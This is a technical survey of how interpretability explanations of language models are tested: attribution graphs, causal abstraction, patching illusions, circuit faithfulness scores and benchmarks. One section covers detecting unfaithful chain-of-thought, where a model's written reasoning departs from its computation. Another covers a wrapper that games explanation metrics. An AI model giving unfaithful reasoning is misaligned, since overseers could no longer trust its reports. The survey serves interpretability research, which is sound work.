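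Other researchers still hold attention fixed, which limits what they can conclude from a null result. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how Qwen-3 models use stored facts about a user. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, ablating the ten main features for reading from memory had no detectably greater effect than ablating random ones, although the model answered 34% of questions correctly. Mao and colleagues therefore restrict this null result to the MLP pathway they traced.

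Error nodes leave a different gap because they affect later features but have no incoming edges, so a computation cannot be traced back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, with the spelling in the request scrambled, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to the model's refusal, but the researchers could not trace where those features came from.

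The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the model answers a question about Michael Jordan because the "can't answer" features are off, a graph of active features doesn't show that. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method works only if someone already has an idea of which prompts to compare.

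### How much of the influence passes through features?

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph consists of features instead of errors. To compute them, an analyst takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. If Â is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

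B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens and never passes through an error node:

replacement = Σ over input tokens e of B(output, e)

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node v, let c(v) be the share of its direct input that does not come from error nodes. The score averages c(v) over the features and the output, weighting each feature by its influence on the output:

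completeness = Σ B(output, v) c(v) / Σ B(output, v)

with the output itself given a weight of 1. For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a single feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% from input tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78.

The most recent values come from Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, who trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method keeps exactly 360 features active per token but lets training decide how to spread them across the layers. The middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, got up to 14 each, while the last layer got fewer than one on average. They compared four designs on the same 100 prompts:

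| CLT design | Active features per token | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK across layers | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK across layers and batches | 289 | 0.578 | 0.889 |

Even with the best design, 38% of the influence on the output started at an error node. This is hard to see from the completeness score of 0.902, which measures only one step back from each node. Zhuo and colleagues also tested only prompts for which the model's top prediction was correct, so the scores may not apply to prompts it gets wrong.

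More active features can raise the replacement score without improving reconstruction. JumpReLU ranked second on replacement although it left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, more than any other design. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its ranking to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes. Because both scores are calculated from the replacement model, a high score doesn't establish that the original model uses the same features in the same way.

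### Checking a chain of thought against a circuit

In the addition case, people compared the model's explanation with its circuit by reading both. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to automate such comparisons for longer reasoning. Their method, CIE-Scorer, picks a few tokens in each sentence of a chain of thought, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces a small attribution graph from these tokens and compresses the graph into a vector with a neural network. The vectors for all the sentences form an "internal" graph of the reasoning.

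CIE-Scorer then builds an "external" graph from the model's activations on the same sentences and measures the distance between the two graphs. It treats a distance above a chosen threshold as a sign of unfaithfulness. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reasoning about four sets of questions, the method agreed with human labels of faithful and unfaithful reasoning in 69% to 78% of cases. A language model that judged only the written reasoning agreed with the labels in 53% to 74% of cases.

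The improvement suggests that attribution graphs contain useful information about which chains people consider unfaithful. It does not show that the method detects a mismatch between what the model wrote and what it computed. The "external" graph also comes from internal activations, and Shen and colleagues trained the system to make the distance small for chains labelled faithful and large for the others. Annotators based the labels on signs such as reasoning constructed to justify a predetermined answer, not on a known internal cause.

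The detector also transferred unevenly. In most pairings that involved the mathematical questions, a detector trained on one set and tested on another had less than half the F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of a detector trained on the test set's own domain. A distance between graphs also does not identify which step of the reasoning is wrong, whereas comparing the carry with the separate size estimate did so for 36 + 59.

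## When is an explanation causally valid?

An attribution score, a surrogate's rule and a circuit all imply predictions about what would happen if something changed. In the invented scores for the Mary and John sentence, the later "John" got +1.4, so replacing that word should lower the logit difference by about 1.4. An explanation is causally valid for a stated set of interventions if it predicts their effects and the interventions are fair tests of the model. The set matters because an explanation can correctly predict the effects of deleting words but not the effects of paraphrasing them.

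### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues turn this standard into two conditions. The first, agreement, compares a predicted change in the output with the observed one:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

Here Δ is the change in a logit measured after the intervention, Δ̂ is the change the explanation predicted, and ξ is the tolerated error. If the score predicted that replacing "John" would lower the logit difference by 1.4 and it fell by 1.3, the two would agree within a tolerance of 0.2. The second condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the altered input or activation. Otherwise the measured effect may only show how the model behaves in situations that training didn't cover.

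Deletion scores automatically satisfy agreement for removing one word, because they measure the effect of that removal. They can still fail it when two words are removed together, as with the two inputs to AND. Validity is the larger problem for deletion scores, except in models trained on masked text, such as Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B. Gradient scores have the opposite weakness. They describe tiny changes accurately, but people usually want to know the effect of removing or replacing a whole word.

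External explanations can often pass the validity test, because a researcher can check them with ordinary inputs, but the agreement test is harder. The loan surrogate matched 95% of the model's decisions until one feature changed without the other. A written explanation implies no number, so someone must first turn it into a prediction, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their prompt edits. Madsen and colleagues count chain of thought as failing agreement, because standard training does not tie the text to the computation. Their verdict does not hold in every case, since most of Qwen3-4B's stated steps passed a test on its activations, though the training does not guarantee such a result.

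Circuits have trouble with both conditions. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, which does not ensure that its features are the units the model computes with, so researchers have to intervene on the features to establish that they are. Ordinary training never overwrites an activation with a value from another prompt, so nearly every internal intervention on an ordinary model is invalid under the strict definition. Madsen and colleagues built their own model to meet this definition, but the definition is less useful for judging models not built that way. A looser requirement is that the altered activations resemble those the model produces on real text.

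Even an explanation that meets both conditions can mislead. Madsen and colleagues describe a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. An attribution might predict exactly what happens when someone suppresses the concept, but the label would still mislead readers about why.

### When attribution methods agree only with each other

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether agreement among several attribution methods confirms their scores. They ran sentences from movie reviews through GPT-2 small and used an SAE to split its layer-7 activations into 32,768 features. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from those features whether a sentence was positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction.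 To measure actual effects, they increased each feature's activity inside GPT-2 small and recorded the change in its logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful".

For a neural-network probe that used 116 features, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects, towards "wonderful" or "awful", were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Interventions were evidently still needed even though the methods agreed with one another.

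The SHAP scores explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2 small, which may not use the same features to choose its next word, so these figures do not show that SHAP misdescribes the probe. The poor result on direction also comes partly from averaging, which is easiest to see with the linear probe that Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested. They averaged each feature's SHAP score over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, that average equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and in the baseline sentences. Both sets came from the same dataset, so the difference should be near zero and its sign largely due to chance. The probe's raw weights, which don't have this problem, correlated at 0.41 with the measured direction. SHAP scores for single sentences also did better on direction than the averages, but their correlations stayed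 below 0.15.

In another test, the researchers made known edits to sentences, either adding a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting a sentence's only sentiment word, and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activity had changed. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, although GPT-2 small's logit difference still moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. It may also be hard to identify a word's features from the scores once the word is gone.

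The study covers one small model, one layer, one SAE and one task, and some of its correlations depended on which features the researchers sampled. It gives good reason to check attributions of internal features by intervention, but its exact figures may not carry over to other models.

### Necessity, sufficiency and self-repair

Mueller and colleagues start their survey of causal interpretability from the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence. An event E depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. These two conditions correspond roughly to sufficiency and necessity, which require different experiments. Copying a component's clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Ablating the component in a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

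A component can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, like either input to an OR gate, or necessary without being sufficient, like either input to an AND gate. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit and kept 87% of the logit difference, which showed that the circuit's 26 heads were nearly sufficient, given the MLP layers. The experiment could not show that those heads were necessary, because another group of heads might have produced the same result.

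Language models contain such substitutes, and some, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, become active only after other components are ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports something similar in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer causes another to increase its contribution. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and later heads add an extra 1.4 when it is ablated. Ablation then lowers the logit by only 0.6, and a researcher who relies only on that number will underestimate what the head normally does.

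*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) compares the direct contribution of every attention head in Pythia-1B with the total effect of replacing that head's output, using a million tokens of text. Later layers partly compensated for the loss of many heads, but a small, noticeable effect usually remained.

One remedy is to hold later heads at their original values, as path patching does, so that they cannot compensate. This measures what the head contributed on the original run, which is what someone needs to know to explain how the model produced an answer. Ordinary ablation measures what the model would do without the head, which is more useful to someone who plans to disable a behaviour. Removing suspected substitutes together also helps if there are only a few.

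### Activations that no input produces

Replacing an activation with its average in an ablation can produce an unnatural value. Suppose a model represented the days of the week as seven points evenly spaced on a circle. Their average would be the centre of the circle, which represents no day. Ablating with that average would show how later layers respond to the centre, but it might show little about how they use the day.

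Patching in values from a second prompt is safer, but the combination can still be unnatural. Patching one head combines that head's output on one sentence with every other head's output on another, and there may be no single sentence that produces both.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls an altered activation divergent if it lies outside the range the model naturally produces for the relevant class of inputs. Some divergence is harmless, for example because later components ignore the unusual part. Divergence is pernicious if it switches on a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output once activated. The researcher may then credit the patched component with an effect it never has in ordinary use.

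### Matching a network to an algorithm

A researcher may want to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, as well as whether a component matters. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network follows an algorithm. An algorithm abstracts a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network always lead to the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the theory to describe activation patching, circuit analysis, SAEs and several other methods in common terms.

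The standard experiment is an interchange intervention, which sets one variable to the value it has on another input. For example, the school method of addition uses a carry, c, which is 1 if the last digits sum to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64, c is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, c is 0. If we copy only that 0 into the first sum, the school method gives 8 tens and a last digit of 1, or 81. We then run the network on 27 + 64, replace the activation that supposedly stores c with its value on 18 + 11, and check whether the network also answers 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

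The variable may not have a neuron to itself. As an invented example, let t be the sum of the tens digits, and suppose two neurons store t + 2c and t − 2c:

| | t | c | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 18 + 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 27 + 64 with c from 18 + 11 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Copying either neuron from 18 + 11 would change t as well as c. To change c alone, we have to keep the sum of the two neurons at 16 and copy only their difference, which is 0 for 18 + 11. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such directions by training. It rotates the activations, swaps the first few coordinates between two inputs, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs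 match the algorithm's as often as possible. In the example, it would need to find a rotation of 45 degrees.

### Resampling everything that should not matter

An interchange intervention on c leaves most of the network as it was, so it is a weak test of whether the hypothesis has left something out. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests for this more strictly. It treats a hypothesis as a claim about which activations one can replace without affecting the model's behaviour, and then replaces them.

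Suppose the hypothesis is that one group of heads contributes only the value of c and a second group is irrelevant to addition. On 27 + 64, a researcher could replace the first group's outputs with those from a random sum that also has a carry, such as 38 + 45, and the second group's outputs with those from any sum. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer 91. If the first group also conveys the tens digits, or the second group contributes to the addition, the answer will tend to change. Redwood Research used this method to refine accounts of how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

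A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing without being informative. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. Causal scrubbing can detect hypotheses that leave out too much, but researchers need a separate criterion to favor specific ones.

### The dispute over patching illusions

DAS looks for any direction that gives the right output when swapped. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that the network may not use the direction DAS finds. Their toy network outputs its input, x. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The units are (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5, giving outputs of 1 and 5.

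We now patch from the second run into the first along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The runs differ by 4 on unit 1 and by 0 on unit 2, so the patch adds the average difference, 2, to both. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred x, although unit 3, which normally carries it to the output, still holds 1. The patch changed the output through a pathway that the network never uses. It took the difference in unit 1, which has no effect on the output, and used it to activate unit 2, which affects the output but is normally inactive.

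Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. It seemed to encode the order of the names in the Mary and John task, although that layer contributes very little to the circuit Wang and colleagues found. They argue that similar directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and that it is implausible that all of them represent the variable. They don't reject the method, since DAS found a direction for the same variable in the residual stream that also passed checks of how later heads used it.

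Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues consider a direction illusory if most of its effect disappears when they discard the part that the next layer's weights ignore and patch only the remainder. This test can't be right, because it also rejects unit 3 of the toy network, the direction that everyone agrees is genuine. When Wu and colleagues applied the test to unit 3, the patched output fell from 5 to 1.8.

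The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. If the remainder is rescaled to length 1, it restores the output to 5, but so does the remainder of the suspicious direction. At either length, the genuine direction does no better than the suspicious one, so the test cannot distinguish them in this network. Checking whether the patched state is natural does not help, because patching unit 3 alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either. That patch is harmless only because nothing else in the network uses unit 1, and a researcher has to look at the connections to know this.

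Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak. Interchanging the directions in its MLP layers gave the required name in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their study of another model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had measured the fall in the logit difference, which can be substantial without changing the top answer. The low accuracy is a fair objection to calling this a convincing false discovery, but it does not affect the toy example, in which a patch produced exactly the right output by the wrong route.

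### Can any network implement any algorithm?

A rotation is a restrictive way to relate activations to an algorithm's variables, and the definition of causal abstraction allows far more flexible maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that causal abstraction becomes trivial if the maps are unrestricted, because for any algorithm that performs the task, some map makes the network match it perfectly. The theorem assumes that the set of inputs is countable, that the network performs the task, and that it has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Each layer must also give every input a different activation and, for each possible output, have some activation that leads to it.

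The map can act like a lookup table. No two inputs share an activation, so a mixture of two activations can contain enough information to identify what the researcher swapped. A flexible map can then send each mixture to an activation that makes the network give the same answer as the algorithm, in which case the match is due more to the map than to the network.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. They tested Pythia models on sentences like the Mary and John one, using an algorithm whose single variable records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, even models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy, whereas with a linear map, accuracy came close to perfect only after training. The theorem does not guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or that it will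 work on new inputs, but these results came from held-out examples, so the problem also arises in practice. Repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network is a sensible control.

One response is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that networks store variables as directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that no pretrained large language model was then known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. That makes the restriction reasonable, though a linear search would miss any variable that was stored nonlinearly.

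### Spurious features that pass with linear maps

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can make two unrelated directions look like a single variable. One direction has to separate the inputs into two clusters, and the other has to change the output when a researcher moves the activation along it. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, a map can link the two directions so that swapping the first moves the activation along the second. Unlike in the toy network, both directions may play a role in the model's computation, but not together.

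The researchers demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". In Pythia-1B, they found a linear map that made the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number.

The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case because researchers might expect to find it. Ordinary DAS failed to find it in Llama-3.1-8B, which gets over 99% of such sums right. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then allowed the map to stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, and the search succeeded. But within those two dimensions in layer 20, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that raised or lowered the answer by 10. The corresponding directions were not perpendicular for subject-verb number agreement, which is a genuine case.

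They also removed the two dimensions, which lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The supposed carry variable was therefore sufficient to change the answer in the predicted way but almost unnecessary for doing the sum. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair could hide a real role, so the ablation is strong evidence but not proof. Causal scrubbing might not have caught the problem either. It would combine these two dimensions from one sum with the rest of the layer from another, and the map had learned to handle that kind of mixture.

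## How are explanations scored?

The supposed carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B would score well if tested by swapping and badly if tested by removal. Nearly every score for an explanation comes from a single experiment of this kind, so readers need to know which one was used.

### Deleting the highlighted words

Two common scores for input attribution treat the highest-scoring tokens as the explanation, e. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when those tokens are deleted. Sufficiency compares its confidence on those tokens alone with its confidence on the full text:

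comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Here f is the probability the model assigns to the label it chose for the full text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses these forms, which reverse the original sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If a classifier is 0.7 confident that a film review is positive and 0.4 confident after the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

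The two scores rank AND and OR in opposite orders. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the explanation highlights only x₁. For AND, comprehensiveness is 1 and sufficiency is −1, because neither input is enough alone. For OR, comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is also 0, its highest possible value here, because either input is enough alone. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean that the method picked the wrong words, or that it picked the right ones and other words in the text convey the same information.

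Both scores also depend on how many tokens count as highlighted. A deletion curve avoids this choice by deleting tokens one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and averaging the results:

deletion score = (1/n) × Σ over k of f(x without the top k tokens)

If the confidence after each of four deletions is 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is the mean, 0.2. A worse ordering might give 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.525, so a lower score is better. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds tokens in the same order, so a higher score is better.

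All these scores use the model's output on text with words removed, and Hsia and colleagues showed how to exploit this. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was an ordinary text, the highlighted words alone or the text without them, and combined it with a classifier. The combined system passed ordinary texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and highlights for those texts stayed the same. It gave full confidence in the original label for the highlighted words alone, and zero confidence in that label for the text without them.

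On film reviews, when the explanation was the tenth of the words with the highest attention weights, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, and the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4. Sufficiency rose only from −0.11 to −0.09, because the original classifier's predictions were already confident with the highlighted words alone. Even randomly chosen words had a combined score of 0.77 with the wrapper, compared with 0.37 for LIME, the best method without it.

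This trick makes the scores unreliable for comparing the explainability of two models, especially if a developer has a reason to inflate them. It requires control of the model, so it does not show that an attribution method can inflate its scores when the model is fixed. Even with a fixed model, confidence may fall partly because the shortened text is strange.

The proposed repairs have problems of their own. Retraining the model on texts with the highlighted words removed makes such texts familiar to it, but produces a different model from the one the explanation was about. EVAL-X instead trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the label from the highlighted words. Its designers meant it to catch explanations that encode the label in the choice of which words to highlight, but Hsia and colleagues found two ways to do this that earned optimal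 scores.

### Running a circuit on its own

The usual score for a circuit resembles sufficiency. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit C and measure how much of the full model's performance remains:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is a metric such as the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit alone 2.5, then

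faithfulness = (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8

Without the subtraction, an empty circuit would score 0.5/3.0, or 0.17. The sufficiency score that Barez and colleagues recommend omits the subtraction, so the circuit being scored would get 0.83.

Normalised faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out attention heads that work against the right answer, because the circuit then does better at the task than the full model. For example, such a circuit might reach 3.5 on the task metric, giving a normalised faithfulness of 1.2.

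A score of exactly 1 can also mislead, because m is an average over many prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is +4 on one question and −2 on another, which it gets wrong, while the circuit gives +1 on both. Both averages are 1, so faithfulness is 1, although the circuit fails to reproduce the model's mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem by separating the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. On one set of science questions, Llama 3.1 got 464 right and 122 wrong.

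Faithfulness measures what the circuit can do alone, so it leaves open whether the model needs it. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add a score for necessity, which they call "kill":

kill = [m(N) − m(N without C)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

If removing the circuit above lowers the full model from 3.0 to 2.0, kill is 1.0/2.5, or 0.4. When a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.8 but a kill of 0.4, other parts of the network can probably do the same job. Removal might also break components that the model needs for other tasks, so a third score, "net", subtracts the average damage to those tasks. If the same removal reduced performance on them by an average of 30%, net would be 0.4 - 0.3, or 0.1.

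The same circuit can score very differently in different experiments. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compares circuits from three gradient-based methods on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. All three scored a perfect 1.00 on recovery by patching, but under zero ablation, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero, they scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22. The circuit that scored 0.22 contained two-thirds of the 15 heads that *CircuitKIT* treats as the known answer, slightly more than the others. This mismatch may mean that zero ablation is a poor test here or that the accepted list of heads is a poor standard.

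### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Before 2025, most papers tested their methods on their own choice of tasks, models and metrics. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues presented that year, standardises all three. It has separate tracks for locating circuits and for locating variables such as the carry in addition. Its four tasks are completing sentences like the Mary and John one, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions. The five models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B and a small model with a known circuit. MIB uses each of the first four models only on tasks where it is at least 75% accurate, and the leaderboard uses a private test set.

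For circuits, the benchmark plots faithfulness F against the share k of the model's edges in the circuit and summarises the curve with two areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that match the full model. For example, suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 with almost no edges, 1.0 with half of them and 1.0 with all of them, while method B's have 1.0, 1.6 and 1.0. If faithfulness changes linearly between these points, B has the better CPR (1.3 versus 0.9), but A has the better CMD (0.1 versus 0.3).

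These areas depend little on small circuits, the ones a person could hope to understand. MIB tests ten circuit sizes, and the circuits with up to 1% of the edges together affect less than 2% of the area. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a logarithmic scale for circuit size to give small circuits more weight.

On the MIB benchmark, the best methods for locating circuits were attribution methods and mask optimisation, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives CMD scores, where lower is better, on the private test set. On the Mary and John task, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scored between 0.01 and 0.04 across the four ordinary models, while random selection scored 0.69 to 0.75. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would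 also score about 0.75. Scores on the harder science questions were worse, from 0.22 to 0.37 for Llama 3.1.

On the variables track, supervised alignment with distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers and types of test. The first column comes from an additional set of questions about cities:

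| What the method swaps | City's continent | Carry | Multiple-choice answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75% | 54% | 94% |
| Selected neurons | 68% | 47% | 86% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 38% | 80% |
| The entire activation | 53% | 35% | 77% |

The comparison somewhat favours distributed alignment search, which learns its directions from examples of the variable being tested, while researchers train SAEs without knowing which variable someone will later look for. But the neurons didn't have this advantage over the SAE features, since the method learned which neurons or features to select in both cases.

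### The shared task and later entries

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited other researchers to improve on these results. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of individual edges.

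The gains varied by task and model. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, averaging four methods raised CPR (higher is better) to 2.43, from 1.85 for the older method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Discarding unstable edges lowered CMD (lower is better) from 0.03 to 0.02 on the same task and model, but the same team's CMD on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 was 0.45, against 0.14 for the older method. The path method matched the best CMD on GPT-2 small but scored 0.57 on the same task with Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was a clear winner. They did not compare running times, and results are missing for many combinations of method and model.

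The CPR and CMD scores come from different sets of circuits. The averaging method's CPR of 2.43 means that faithfulness averaged 2.43, so the CMD of those circuits must be at least 1.43, yet the method's reported CMD was 0.03. A method can therefore get excellent scores on both metrics without producing a single circuit that does.

One team entered the variables track with two nonlinear extensions of distributed alignment search. The extensions raised the continent score for Llama 3.1 from 75% to 83% and 84%, but only one was tested on the carry, and it did no better than the original. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may find a variable that the model lacks. The warning is credible because such maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights.

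Overshoot has become more evident in later results. *Matryoshka attribution* reported in September 2026 that its method, which learns attribution scores by training, led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6. If this score is a CPR, like the paper's own test results, the method's circuits recovered on average more than five times the full model's performance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found significant overshoot in the method's circuits for GPT-2 small. Their own method, JuntaLearner, beat the released circuits on CMD, kill and net, although they designed the kill and net scores themselves.

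Relevance patching has also done well on CMD. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested it outside the leaderboard, on five tasks with Llama 3.1, and it had the best score on three and the second best on two.

### Predicting new outputs

Written explanations have no components to ablate, so the usual test is simulatability, or whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs on new inputs. Barez and colleagues define the benefit as

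utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people correctly predict 70% of a model's answers without an explanation and 79% with one, the explanation's utility is 9 percentage points. It removes 30% of their errors, which is how Mayne and colleagues expressed the score. The test inputs have to be new, because an explanation that repeats the model's answer would make that answer easy to predict.

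A useful explanation can still be wrong about the model, as the rule about payday loans was. Simulatability is therefore evidence about causes only if the new inputs distinguish between the possible causes. Simulatability also depends on the person or model making the predictions, since a predictor that already understands the task has less to gain from the explanation.

Other tests don't check whether an explanation makes correct predictions. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, used a language model to write explanations of attribution maps and circuit graphs for OLMo-2. The same model listed the factual claims in its explanations, and a program checked them against the underlying data. It verified between 86.8% and 100% of claims, depending on the type of explanation. When claims were too abstract to compare directly with the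 data, the model that wrote them also judged them. More importantly, an explanation can pass this test by accurately describing a misleading attribution map.

Eidt and Feldhus also gave 18 computer science students multiple-choice questions about the displays. Novices got 95% right and the most experienced students 100%. The test had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. The questions tested whether students understood the analysis, not whether they could predict what OLMo-2 would do.

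### Scoring a feature's label

Researchers score automatic labels for neurons and SAE features with a narrower version of the simulation test. OpenAI researchers introduced the standard procedure in 2023. One language model reads texts that activate a neuron and writes a label, such as "words about dogs". Another model uses only the label to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a perfect label scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. In a version that needs less compute, the second model only sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't.

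An explanation's score depends heavily on the texts used to test it. For example, every sum that activates the "_6 + _9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku ends in 5, so testing only on those sums could not expose the mistaken label "any sum ending in 5". Exposing the error requires a sum such as 2 + 3, which fits the label but does not activate the feature. Random text rarely includes such a counterexample, particularly for a feature that is active on one token in 100,000.

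Even a perfect label of this kind describes only what activates the feature. Finding out how the feature affects the output requires an intervention.

### Models whose algorithm is known

The scores above compare an explanation with a model's behaviour because nobody knows the true mechanism. Researchers can also build models whose mechanism they do know. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might reverse a sequence or calculate the proportion of its tokens that are the letter x. Researchers then know which heads and MLP layers carry out each step, so they can check whether a method finds them. Tracr produced the two tiny transformers on which ACDC succeeded when it replaced activations with zeros and did poorly when it replaced them with corrupted activations.

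Compiled weights look little like trained ones, so a method could succeed on them and fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench, a 2024 collection, instead contains small transformers trained so that swapping a component's activation has the effect that a known algorithm predicts, and components outside the intended circuit have no effect. The weights are more realistic, but the models are small and their training was unusual.

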